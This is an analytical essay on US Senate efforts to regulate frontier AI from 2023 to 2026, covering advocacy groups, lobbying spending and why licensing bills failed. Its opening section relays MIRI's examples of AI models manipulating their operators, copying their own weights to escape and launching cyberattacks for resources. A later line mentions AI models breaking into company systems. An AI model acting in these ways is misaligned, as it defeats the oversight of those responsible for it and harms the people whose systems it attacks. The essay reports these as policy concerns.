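The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) offers the best test of influence because its comments, the framework that preceded them and the bill that followed are all public. Mitt Romney's group had asked for comments on the framework, which dealt only with people misusing AI. MIRI replied on 17 May 2024 that it was an "excellent first step" but should also cover harm from a model's own behaviour, even when the user is careful and means well. Its mild example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had threatened users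 in 2023 although Microsoft did not intend it to. Its more serious examples were a model that launches a cyberattack to get more resources, copies its own weights to another computer, or manipulates the people who operate it.

A frontier model might do damage during training or while its developer uses it internally. A check just before release would then come too late, so MIRI wanted testing to start during training.

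| MIRI's request, May 2024 | The Romney group's bill, December 2024 |
|---|---|
| Test for dangers from a model's own behaviour | The office may not require tests for anything except CBRN and cyber risks |
| Test during development as well as before release | Red-teaming standards apply during training, but only to CBRN and cyber risks |
| Secure models against escaping as well as against theft | Security standards for model weights, with no mention of escape |
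| Let the regulator change the compute threshold quickly | The Commerce Department recommends changes every two years and Congress decides |
| Require outside audits of safety and security | The developer runs the safety test; the office may set up ways to verify security |

The sponsors rejected MIRI's main request. Their framework had left out loss of control, and the bill goes further by forbidding the office to require tests for it. The bill's definition of red-teaming mentions "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" but limits the term to CBRN and cyber risks.

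The partial matches are also weak evidence of MIRI's influence. The April framework already called for safeguards during development, protection against theft and regular review of the threshold, so the sponsors did not need MIRI to suggest them. The option to verify security measures is closest to what MIRI asked for, but regulators commonly have such powers.

MIRI argued that a fixed computing threshold would become outdated before Congress could change it. It estimated that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. That power would halve three times in the two years before the Commerce Department's first recommendation, so a developer could by then match a 10²⁶-operation model with about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations. Congress would still have to pass a law after that. MIRI wanted the regulator to be able to change the threshold without new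 legislation, and eventually to replace it with thresholds based on what models can do.

MIRI's case for testing models' own behaviour was harder to turn into law. To test for misuse, experts can choose a dangerous task and see whether a person with the model can complete it. To test for dangers from the model itself, MIRI said, they would have to find out everything it can do, and nobody had a reliable way of knowing when they had found everything. MIRI thought this was a reason to fund research early. A senator could reasonably have concluded that an office with $50 million should begin with tests that already existed. But that does not explain why the sponsors banned the office from requiring the other tests later.

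MIRI's chief executive took part in one of Schumer's Insight Forums, and MIRI submitted comments to the Romney group, which had invited them from anyone. MIRI agreed with the Romney group that extreme risks needed a law, but its comments had no clear effect on the group's bill.

Later bills did include loss of control. Blumenthal and Hawley included it in their 2025 testing bill, which MIRI welcomed, but Blumenthal had been talking since July 2023 about systems that resist being turned off. In the House, *The Frontier Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, lists "loss of control" of a model among its critical safety incidents. That list closely resembles one in California's SB 53, whose author, state senator Scott Wiener, had earlier written SB 1047. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047. In California, an outside group that sponsors a bill formally backs it and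 often helps write it. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* describes support from over 70 academic researchers, several unions and more than 4,000 people who called the governor's office, though the governor vetoed the bill. Advocates may therefore have influenced federal drafting more through California legislation than by writing to senators.

### Draft laws and the call for licences

The Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group led by Jason Green-Lowe, drafted its own model bill. Its fundraising appeal, *Support CAIP's advocacy work in 2025*, called the bill the group's biggest accomplishment. The draft covered data centre monitoring, third-party safety evaluations, and liability. Only monitoring appears in the Romney group's bill, which would require owners of large data centres to report the centres' locations. The sponsors had a nearer source for that idea in President Biden's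 executive order, from which they copied the figure of 10²⁰ operations per second.

The center also said that congressional offices had invited it to suggest edits to AI safety bills and had accepted some of its changes. That would be direct influence on legislation, but the center was asking for money, and outsiders can rarely check such claims because offices do not usually publish their early drafts. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm claimed more specifically that it had helped to win $10 million for the AI Safety Institute by organising a letter from members of both parties. Other groups also wanted the institute to receive the money, so the lobbying arm's share of the credit is uncertain. The funding did not give the institute any power over companies.

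The Future of Life Institute set out its detailed proposals in *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), a response to the roadmap that Schumer's group published in May 2024. The institute praised the senators' grasp of the subject but warned that leaving the details to committees could delay a law until it was too late. It proposed requiring developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to get a licence and to prove a model safe before releasing it. Independent auditors, working for the government or accredited by it, would be able to prohibit a release. A new federal authority could start inside the Energy or Commerce Department and become more independent later, as the government's cybersecurity agency had done within the Department of Homeland Security.

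The institute did not want the law to depend on training compute alone. It suggested several tests, any one of which would be enough to bring a model under the rules. Its examples were 10²⁵ training operations, 100 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens of training data, or a certain score on a test of abilities. This would make evasion harder, but the example figures were far too low for a law aimed at the frontier. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020 and would have needed a licence. So would the smallest version of Llama 3, a model that Meta published in April 2024 and that people can run on a good laptop. It has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

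6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

That is about 1/140 of the Romney group's threshold. Higher parameter and data figures would have better served the institute's stated aim of sparing smaller developers.

Like these proposals, the Romney group's bill includes a power to forbid release and an office in the Commerce Department. The group had already suggested both in April, two months before the institute published its paper. The bill does not require a licence or create new liability, and it leaves testing to developers.

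### Endorsements of S. 5616

Two advocacy groups praised the Romney group's bill within a day of its introduction in December 2024, and both described it as stronger than it was.

In *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, a statement issued by Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie said the bill would guard against both "misuse and misalignment" and set up an office to "evaluate and test" frontier models. MIRI had asked the sponsors to cover misalignment, which means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The bill does not use the word or require any test for it, and the office would grade tests that developers had run. Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the bill the first comprehensive legislation on existential risks from AI. Calling the risks existential is defensible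 if he meant that an engineered pandemic could threaten civilisation, but the bill refers to national security.

In the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), Green-Lowe correctly described the bill as covering only weapons and cyberattacks, but he got smaller details wrong. He wrote that the office would have an assistant secretary, but the bill calls for an under secretary. He also wrote that the office would use 50 technical experts to review models, but 50 is only the most it could hire outside civil service rules. The bill does separately require the office to have staff who understand AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics.

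Green-Lowe also praised a "presumption of approval" that Senator Hassan's office had announced but that is not in the bill, so he may have relied on the sponsors' summary. If he did, his praise shows that he agreed with what the sponsors said they were doing, but it is poor evidence that he helped write the bill.

The endorsements had little chance of changing the outcome. Green-Lowe acknowledged that the bill had come too late to pass and called it a "blueprint for action in 2025".

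### Fellows in Senate offices

In October 2023, *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy was a grant-making organisation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators who worked with Schumer on AI, each had one of these fellows. Blumenthal also had one, who had come directly from OpenAI. Lazzaro (2023) summarised *Politico*'s investigation for *Fortune* in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*.

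The arrangement was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets non-profits pay people who work temporarily in government. Open Philanthropy had published its support for the 2022 group on its website, including each fellow's name and placement. It recommended $2,869,940 for 15 fellows, or about $191,000 each, including the cost of running the programme. Two of the 15 worked in the Senate, one for Heinrich and one for a Commerce subcommittee. Ten went to think tanks and other non-profits.

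Critics said that the network pushed Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules on present harms, which would restrict technology companies sooner. Critics also alleged a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" to help write its own rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

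Remco Zwetsloot ran the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the non-profit that had taken over the fellowship. He replied in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that government needed technical staff it could not easily recruit, and that Horizon took no policy positions. Fellows trained part-time for about ten weeks, then worked for a year or two at a government office or think tank, on subjects they chose with their host. Horizon refused money from donors who wanted particular policies. Zwetsloot, who had been a contractor at OpenAI for a few months, also said that people who had worked for AI companies were sometimes among those companies' sharpest critics.

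The charge of diversion does not fit the Senate's output very well. The three senators working with Schumer produced a roadmap that asked for research money, privacy law and help for workers, and left compulsory testing for later. If their fellows were there to obtain strict rules on catastrophic risk, they failed. Blumenthal did propose licences for frontier models, but Altman had publicly asked him for them in May, and Hawley put his name to the same framework even though the reports did not connect his office to the programme. Whether an office had a fellow is therefore a poor guide to what it proposed.

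The conflict-of-interest charge is harder to dismiss, because it does not depend on whether any fellow changed anything. Someone who went straight from OpenAI to the office of the senator designing a licensing scheme that would cover OpenAI had at least an apparent conflict, whatever that person believed. Even without a political test, Horizon could draw most of its fellows from a small community with similar worries. The *Examiner* found a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee whose work included "supporting export controls" on chips, a policy that many people in that community favour. It also reported that fellows disagreed with one another and that some had written against apocalyptic arguments about AI. By its count, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

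Fellows give advocates closer access than a comment letter does, because they are in the room when staff discuss a draft. This makes influence more likely but harder to document. Nobody has published a draft that shows a fellow adding or removing a provision in either Senate proposal.

### Lobbying money

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported spending $230,000 on federal lobbying from July to September 2024, in a quarterly disclosure required by US law. One of its two lobbyists had been Klobuchar's chief of staff, and the other had been chief economist of the Senate Homeland Security committee, on which Romney and Hassan sat. These connections would have made it easy to get a meeting. The organisation described its subject only as "responsible governance" of AI and the Commerce Department's budget, so the disclosure does not show whether the organisation discussed the Romney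 group's plans.

| Organisation | Period | Reported federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| *Advocates* | | |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | April 2024 to January 2026 | $2.81 million |
| Center for AI Policy | 2024 to mid-2025 | $531,720 |
| AI Policy Network | Four filings | $130,000 |
| *Companies* | | |
| OpenAI | 2023 | $260,000 |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $1.7 million |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $3.1 million |
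| Anthropic | January to June 2026 | Over $3.5 million |
| Meta | January to March 2026 | $7.1 million |

The totals for the first two advocates come from Legis1, a site that compiles lobbying records, and the third comes from Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc*. Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025) gives OpenAI's figures, and its *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) gives Meta's. Meta spent about two and a half times as much in three months as Americans for Responsible Innovation spent in 21 months.

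Not all of that money went to AI policy, as Meta lobbies on many other subjects. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic lobbied on military procurement and health care as well as AI rules, and that it was negotiating with the government over export controls on its own models. ProPublica explains that organisations do not have to report small amounts, and that some include spending that does not belong in the reports.

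Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* found that corporations and their trade groups had hired 85 per cent of the people who lobbied on AI in 2023. The US Chamber of Commerce had 81 AI lobbyists, while the Center for AI Policy later had three. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, lobbied on AI at least once in 2025. Counting everyone who reported the subject even once exaggerates the effort. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts*, the head of one industry group said that anyone who had lobbied on technology had "probably rebranded" as an AI lobbyist.

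Lobbying reports also leave out grants, which changes the comparison for the early period. Open Philanthropy's support for its 2022 fellows was 11 times what OpenAI spent on lobbying in 2023. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave Horizon another $11.8 million in 2023, according to the *Examiner*. So when Blumenthal and Hawley wrote their framework, the advocates' largest funder was spending more on policy staff than OpenAI was on lobbyists. The biggest technology companies spent far more. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on lobbying in 2022.

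### Disagreements among advocates

Advocates disagreed about how weak a law to accept. The Future of Life Institute wanted developers to carry the burden of proof, but the Center for AI Policy praised a bill whose procedure put the burden on the government, and called that feature "business-friendly". MIRI had warned in its comments that weak rules might give "an illusion of safety".

A weak law creates an office, staff and reporting duties that Congress can strengthen after an accident, rather than starting from nothing. But it can also persuade busy legislators that they have dealt with the problem, and companies can cite their compliance when somebody proposes stricter rules. Whether advocates should support a weak law depends on whether Congress would return to the subject. Congress failed to pass even the bill for a voluntary testing institute, which suggests that advocates were right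 to take weak laws seriously, but also gives little reason to expect that Congress would strengthen one soon after passing it.

The Future of Life Institute went further on liability than either Senate group by proposing strict liability for the most advanced models. It reasoned that nobody can guard against dangers they cannot foresee, and that an ordinary negligence rule would leave victims of such dangers without compensation. For somewhat weaker models, courts would presume negligence unless the developer proved otherwise.

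It also wanted joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the full amount from any company that shares responsibility. If a start-up adapted a large developer's model and was 10 per cent to blame for $10 million of damage, the victim could claim the whole $10 million from the start-up, which would then have to recover $9 million from the developer. This protects victims when one company is bankrupt or abroad, but it could discourage small companies from building on other people's models. The Center for AI Policy's draft law also included liability reform. Both the Center and Americans for Responsible Innovation still endorsed the Romney group's bill, which gave victims no new right to sue.

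Advocates disagreed most sharply about their relations with AI companies. The Center for AI Safety had sought signatures from company heads because their agreement made the danger harder to dismiss. The Future of Life Institute accused large technology companies of an "out-of-control race". Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argued that many funders would not support public campaigns like hers because they feared losing influence inside the companies. Advocates who work with the companies can reply that outsiders depend on the companies for information about frontier models. But working with them may lead advocates to avoid the demands the companies dislike most, and the public cannot tell from a group's stated positions which demands it dropped for that reason.

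### The groups by 2026

The Center for AI Policy, which had written its own bill when licensing proposals were under discussion, warned donors that its money might last only through the first quarter of 2025. It still reported $74,165 of lobbying in the second quarter, but it closed before Blumenthal and Hawley introduced their bill that September.

Americans for Responsible Innovation hired another lobbying firm in January 2026, Legis1 reported, and Carson testified to the Senate Commerce Committee in March. In late 2025 he had also started Public First, a political group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards, with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. Anthropic gave $20 million to the group's advocacy arm in February 2026, about seven times everything Americans for Responsible Innovation had reported spending on lobbying. The gift made independence from the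 companies a more pressing question, because a developer that would be subject to frontier AI laws was now paying for campaigns to elect candidates who support those laws.

Others made stronger demands. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. MIRI, which had called Romney's framework an excellent first step, now argued for an international halt. Newer groups, including the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI Action, began lobbying Congress. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

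## Why none of the proposals advanced

Timing is the best-supported explanation for the failure of both proposals. Blumenthal and Hawley did not write a licensing bill before the Congress ended, and Romney introduced his bill with almost no time left. The next best explanation is opposition from a few senators who could block AI bills, above all Ted Cruz. Party politics ranks third because the 2024 election ended the AI negotiations but does not explain the lack of progress in the eighteen months before it. General gridlock ranks fourth, and industry opposition last.

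This section orders the reasons by strength of evidence, not importance. Lobbyists and senators mostly talk in private, so companies may have had more influence than anyone can show.

### Timing

Romney's group introduced S. 5616 on 19 December 2024. The next day John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, called it the last day of the 118th Congress, according to the Congressional Record's *Executive Calendar* (2024). The Congress formally lasted until 3 January, but senators were about to leave for Christmas. Even if the bill had skipped committee, its opponents could have forced a cloture vote, and there was no time for one. The bill's page at AIP, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, lists no action after its introduction.

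Romney, who had announced in September 2023 that he would not run again, told Roll Call in June 2024 that his proposal was unlikely to become law that year "because we move as slow as molasses", especially in an election year. Judging by the date, the group probably introduced the bill anyway to leave a text for the next Congress. Supporters saw it the same way. MacKenzie reported that Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called it a "bipartisan launchpad for action next Congress".

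Lateness is a weaker explanation for the failure of Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, which they released almost sixteen months before the Congress ended. "There will be regulation," Blumenthal said at their September 2023 hearing, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. "The only question is, how soon and what?" The "what" was harder to answer, since he and Hawley had not settled which models would need a licence or when the government could refuse one.

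S. 5616 would probably have stalled even if Romney had introduced it in the spring of 2024. Maria Cantwell and Todd Young introduced their bill for a voluntary AI Safety Institute that April, and it lapsed too. Blumenthal and Hawley introduced their testing bill in September 2025, with fifteen months left in the new Congress, and it was still in the Commerce Committee a year later. The comparison with 2025 is imperfect, because by then Cruz chaired that committee and Donald Trump was president.

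### Committees and Senate leaders

In June 2023, Hawley told Axios' *Scoop* (2023) that any AI law would have to "move through the Judiciary Committee". He was then circulating his own outline, which required licences for generative AI models. Three weeks earlier, he had warned at a hearing that companies would capture a new agency. But his Section 230 bill, his testing bill and S. 5616 all went instead to the Commerce Committee, where neither he nor Blumenthal sat.

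Lacking a seat on the Commerce Committee was a handicap, but senators can overcome it with allies there. Blumenthal was also the lead sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act, which Commerce approved in July 2023, less than three months after he introduced it. His partner on that bill, Marsha Blackburn, sat on the committee, and about 70 senators eventually co-sponsored it. S. 5616 also had an ally on Commerce, Jerry Moran, but only five sponsors in all.

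Until January 2025, Cantwell chose which bills the Senate Commerce Committee marked up. She prioritized voluntary standards, research and education. Her choices suggest that she preferred these to licensing, but nobody had introduced a licensing bill for her to turn down.

Charles Schumer controlled the Senate's schedule. Blumenthal thanked him in September 2023 for being "very supportive", so there is no sign that he tried to stop the licensing plan, but his own priorities were different. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks on the Success*, a speech about the second Insight Forum, he called innovation "our north star for AI". When his working group published its roadmap in May 2024, he said election bills came first, according to Axios' *Bipartisan Senate group releases sweeping AI report* (2024).

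On 16 April 2024, the day Romney's group published its framework, Senator Josh Hawley criticised Senate leaders for failing to send AI bills to the floor (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Urges Senate Leadership to Protect Americans and U.S. Elections*, 2024). His complaint was fair for the bills on deepfakes and elections, some of which were ready, but it does not apply to licensing. Even the election bills that Schumer wanted most did not become law, which suggests that a majority leader's support mattered less than Hawley thought.

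Floor time was also scarce. On 10 December 2024, Schumer told the Senate that it would spend the week confirming nominees and that he was trying to agree a disaster aid package before the end of the year (Congressional Record, 2024). Nominations were urgent for Democrats because they were about to lose their majority. When time is this short, leaders pass most other bills by unanimous consent or attach them to a bill that has to pass, such as the annual defence bill, and both routes give a determined minority considerable power.

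Ted Cruz, the ranking member of the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024, did not control the committee's schedule, but he and a few other Republicans kept several AI bills out of must-pass legislation that December, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024). One was the Cantwell–Young bill, which had broad support from both parties and from industry. When Cruz tried in committee to replace that bill with a moratorium on Biden's AI policies, no other senator supported his amendment.

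Young said that nobody had "offered a substantive objection" to the bill and that he was happy to rename it. Cruz, however, objected that such bills extended the Biden administration's approach to regulation. Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) records Cantwell saying at a hearing on 8 May 2025 that seven AI bills from her committee "kind of got stuck in the lame duck" because, she thought, Cruz had not been ready to negotiate. Cruz told the same hearing that guidance documents approved by regulators were "a wolf in sheep's clothing".

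A senator who would not accept a voluntary institute was very unlikely to accept a licence. Cruz had come close to saying so in autumn 2023. Akin's *Sen. Ted Cruz (R-TX) Calls for US Leadership on AI* (2023) reports that he objected to requiring prior approval for AI, arguing that Congress did not understand the risks well enough to judge them. He had been blunter that June, when he said, "Congress doesn't know what the hell it's doing in this area," according to Nextgov's *Congress ‘doesn’t know what the hell it’s doing’ in AI regulation* (2023).

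However, a majority leader with 60 votes and two weeks of free floor time could have overridden Cruz in the summer of 2024. Nobody knows whether licensing had 60 votes, because no one counted. It seems that many senators favoured AI bills but few would give up something else to pass them.

Events in 2026 support the view that a few senators were decisive. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* described Cruz, the committee chair, as content to let AI companies police themselves. By September, he was negotiating with Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. Serious talks about that power began once Cruz and Thune took an interest. But AI models had also just broken into real companies' systems, and those incidents may have moved many senators at once.

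### Party politics, China and doubt about the danger

Many Republicans shared the ideas behind Cruz's objections. "We cannot enact a regulatory regime that slows down innovation," he said in a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee (*Sen. Cruz*), warning that such a regime would let China get ahead. He compared fears about AI with earlier fears of cars, recorded sound, typewriters and weaving machines, and said people had adapted every time.

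Cars are a poor example for his case. Americans adapted to them partly by requiring driving licences, seat belts and crash tests, and the car industry survived. His argument is stronger against rules that a government writes before it understands a technology, which was also his complaint about prior approval.

The Romney group had tried to answer the argument about China. It named its bill the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, and the bill states that new rules should let American industry keep its advantage and not shut out new companies. Schumer also said he wanted to keep the United States first in AI. Supporters and opponents of regulation therefore agreed that the United States should win the race with China, but disagreed about whether a safety review would make it lose. Concern about China can also lead to regulation, as it did with export controls on chips.

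Many senators may also have doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe. Roll Call found only one mention of existential risks in the roadmap and the material published with it, a remark that some participants at a forum were "quite concerned" and others more optimistic. Even Ted Lieu, a House Democrat who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, said he and his colleagues were "still gathering data" on how to prevent AI from helping people build weapons.

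The Romney group's proposal concerned only weapons and cyberattacks, so it should have done better than Blumenthal and Hawley's if doubt about extinction had been the main obstacle. It did at least become a bill in the same Congress, but too late for anyone to learn whether its narrower scope would have won votes.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made AI safety more partisan. In a 2024 article, "Biden Wants to Put AI on a Leash", Cruz and former Republican senator Phil Gramm attacked his policy and praised the light regulation of the early internet, according to Lawfare. The Republican platform that summer promised to repeal the order. S. 5616 used the order's computing thresholds and would have given new powers to the department collecting reports under the order. These links to the order probably made the bill harder for Republicans to support, though no senator appears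 to have given them as a reason.

Republicans then won the presidency and both chambers of Congress. Schumer told the Senate on 10 December that he and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, had agreed that their committees should try to finish AI legislation by the end of the year. He said negotiators felt "quite good" until the election, after which "Senate Republicans chose to walk away". He blamed a "handful" of them and thanked Young and Mike Rounds for their help.

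Other evidence supports Schumer's account, although he had an interest in blaming the other party. A month earlier, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation had said in Roll Call's *Schumer’s AI road map might take GOP detour* (2024) that Congress might wait until the next session to decide on the AI Safety Institute. A party about to take control can expect better terms if it waits a few weeks. Johnson was also less enthusiastic than Schumer implied. "We want to resist overregulating," he said, according to The American Spectator's *Chuck Schumer Is Dead Wrong on AI* (2024), an opinion article against Schumer's plans.

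The election therefore helps explain why Congress passed none of the lighter bills that December. Negotiators were not discussing a licensing law, so the election did not stop one. Republicans also did not use their majority to pass a version they preferred. Young and Cantwell revived their bill only in February 2026, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026).

Some Democrats had also lost interest in prior approval. At the May 2025 hearing, Brian Schatz said he did not think anybody on his side of the committee was proposing it along European lines. Sixteen months later, Klobuchar, another Democrat on the committee, was negotiating over a power to block models. Senators' ideas about AI could evidently change quickly, so it is risky to treat the opinions of late 2024 as a permanent obstacle.

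### Technology bills that got further

Most bills fail, whatever their subject. The Senate numbers its bills roughly in order, so S. 5616's number means that senators introduced more than 5,600 bills in that Congress. That Congress enacted fewer than 300 laws, so even if all of them had started in the Senate, about 95 per cent of Senate bills would have failed.

Technology bills have been particularly unlikely to pass. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," Blackburn told the Senate in July 2025, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. She listed bills that had not passed, on privacy and on AI copies of people's voices and faces. But the Senate did pass some technology bills in 2024, and a few became law.

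| Proposal | Introduced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell it or face a ban | March 2024 | Became law in April 2024 |
| Take It Down Act | June 2024 | Passed the Senate in December 2024; reintroduced and became law in May 2025 |
| Kids Online Safety Act | May 2023 | Passed the Senate 91–3 in July 2024; no House vote |
| DEFIANCE Act, letting victims of sexual deepfakes sue | January 2024 | Passed the Senate by unanimous consent in July 2024; no House vote |
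| Cantwell–Young bill for the AI Safety Institute | April 2024 | Approved in committee in July 2024; lapsed |
| Section 230 bill | June 2023 | Blocked on the floor in December 2023; lapsed |
| S. 5616 | December 2024 | Sent to committee; lapsed |
| Blumenthal–Hawley licensing plan | Never | Remained a framework |

The Kids Online Safety Act is the best comparison, because Blumenthal sponsored it and it would have put a binding duty on large technology companies. It would have required social media platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to children, such as eating disorders and sexual exploitation. The Senate passed it even though the companies' trade associations objected. House leaders did not hold a vote, partly because some Republicans feared that the bill would lead platforms to censor lawful speech. Blackburn was still trying to pass it in 2026, according to IAPP's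 *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*. Even if a licensing bill had passed the Senate, it could easily have stalled in the House too.

The Take It Down Act shows how gridlock can stop a bill that almost nobody opposes. It makes publishing intimate images without consent a crime and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. *Congress May Finally Take on AI in 2025* (Chow, 2024) reports that negotiators put it into a House funding bill in December 2024, which meant the leaders of both chambers had approved it. The funding bill collapsed after some of Trump's allies, including Elon Musk, attacked it for reasons unrelated to the Act.

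Five months later, the Take It Down Act was law. Cruz and Klobuchar sponsored it, and Cruz had just become chair of the committee that handled it. Melania Trump supported it, and victims' families could describe what had happened. Klobuchar told the May 2025 hearing that more than 20 young people had killed themselves in one year over intimate images. Romney, by contrast, had left the Senate, so he could not reintroduce S. 5616, and none of his co-sponsors appears to have done so.

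Congress passed the TikTok law seven weeks after its sponsors introduced it. They presented it as protection against a Chinese company, and congressional leaders attached it to a foreign aid package that had to pass. Concern about technology and national security can evidently lead Congress to legislate quickly, provided the burden falls on a foreign owner. A licensing requirement for frontier models would have applied mainly to American companies that many senators wanted to help.

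None of these successful bills created a new agency or required the government to judge an unfamiliar technology. Their supporters could also point to harm that had already happened or to a foreign rival. In 2023 and 2024, advocates of licensing frontier models had forecasts and expert testimony, but no victims of an AI-assisted attack to point to. That was probably a serious disadvantage, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the others. General gridlock made any given bill likely to fail, but it doesn't explain why the Senate passed some technology bills and left others in committee.

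### Industry opposition

In June 2023, Hawley expected that "very powerful, very rich, very influential corporations" would "circle the wagons" against regulation. If their opposition decided the outcome, bills should have passed or failed according to whether companies liked them.

The companies disagreed about licensing. OpenAI and Microsoft publicly asked for licences in 2023. NVIDIA's chief scientist accepted them for some high-risk uses but dismissed the fear of uncontrollable AI. IBM opposed licences throughout. Chris Padilla, an IBM vice-president, told reporters in June 2024 that courts should instead hold developers and users liable for harm. He also said outside experts could find dangers more easily if companies published their models. As many as 100 IBM executives then went to Washington to meet members of Congress, Roll Call reported.

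IBM had a commercial reason to favor open models, since it sold them, along with advice, to other businesses, while OpenAI's business depended on keeping its best models closed. Padilla's argument that outside experts can find problems in open models works well for ordinary software faults. It is weaker for a model that can help make a weapon, because publishing the model also lets everyone else use it for that purpose.

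Some investors went further than IBM. Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz owns stakes in many AI companies, argued in June 2023 that large AI companies wanted rules that would protect them from start-ups. Chow wrote that Andreessen wanted developers to build AI as fast as possible, and that the industry's supporters had persuaded many policymakers that overregulation would do harm. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political group launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation.

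That money arrived too late to affect the proposals of 2023 and 2024, and the earlier evidence is mixed. Companies supported the Cantwell–Young bill, but Congress did not pass it. Cruz, the senator most responsible for its failure, did not follow the companies' advice, and said at the May 2025 hearing that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported what he called paternalism.

The industry's defeat in a 2025 Senate vote also shows that it could not dictate to the Senate. Several of the biggest technology companies had pressed for a pause in state AI laws, and Cruz put one into a budget bill. On 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. The margin exaggerates the opposition. Blackburn had agreed to a compromise with Cruz and then withdrew less than a day later, and even Cruz voted to remove the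 pause once it was certain to fail.

Opposition to frontier AI bills extends beyond industry. Civil society groups, labour and industry all objected to a June 2026 House draft that addressed catastrophic risks and proposed suspending some state laws, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

The companies' most important influence was probably in helping to convince senators that regulation could make the United States lose its lead, which made licensing sound dangerous before anyone had drafted a proposal. Chow's reporting supports this, but no participant has described a company stopping either Senate proposal.

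### OpenAI's changes of position

OpenAI did more than any other company to put licensing on the Senate's agenda, but later argued against it. In May 2023, Sam Altman asked senators for an agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most capable models. By August 2024, OpenAI was opposing SB 1047, California's bill on frontier models, partly on the grounds that such rules should come from Congress. This was consistent with Altman's testimony, but it also suited OpenAI, which faced a real bill in California and none in Congress.

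Altman clearly broke with his earlier position at the Commerce hearing of 8 May 2025. Cruz asked the witnesses how harmful it would be for the United States to create "a heavy-handed prior approval" process like Europe's, and Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." The question was loaded, and most of his answer was about training data, chips and products rather than safety tests. But he did not mention that he had once asked for a form of prior approval himself, or suggest that a narrower one might work.

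In 2023, Brad Smith of Microsoft had called licences "indispensable" for some high-risk uses. He now agreed with Altman and said pre-approval requirements "would really slow innovation". Both men may have been thinking of state laws as well as a federal licence, but senators listening to them would still have concluded that the two best-known corporate supporters of licensing had given up on it.

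Altman explained the change to Schatz by saying that he had become more afraid of regulation going too far as he learned more about how the world works, though he also said that self-regulation was not enough and that "some policy is good". Later in the hearing, he complained that European rules had delayed some of OpenAI's new products there by months. Gary Marcus, who had testified beside him in 2023, did not accept this as an honest change of mind. He wrote in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* that the question of whether Altman could be trusted now had "a clear answer".

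The record is also consistent with OpenAI acting in its own interest. In 2023, it had the strongest model and little to fear from rules that slowed its rivals. By 2025, it faced strong competitors in the United States and China, and a president who wanted less regulation. This is an inference about motive, and Altman's own account could also be true.

The break also came four months after S. 5616 lapsed, so it cannot have caused either proposal to fail, unless OpenAI had been telling senators something different in private. It may have hurt the chances of the testing bill that Blumenthal and Hawley introduced that September.

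OpenAI's position changed again in 2026. Days after President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to submit models for voluntary testing, Altman went to Washington. He asked Congress to pay for more testing at the Commerce Department and to hire experts in biological weapons and cybersecurity, but not to require federal approval before release, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. Under this approach, the government could not block a model that its tests found dangerous.

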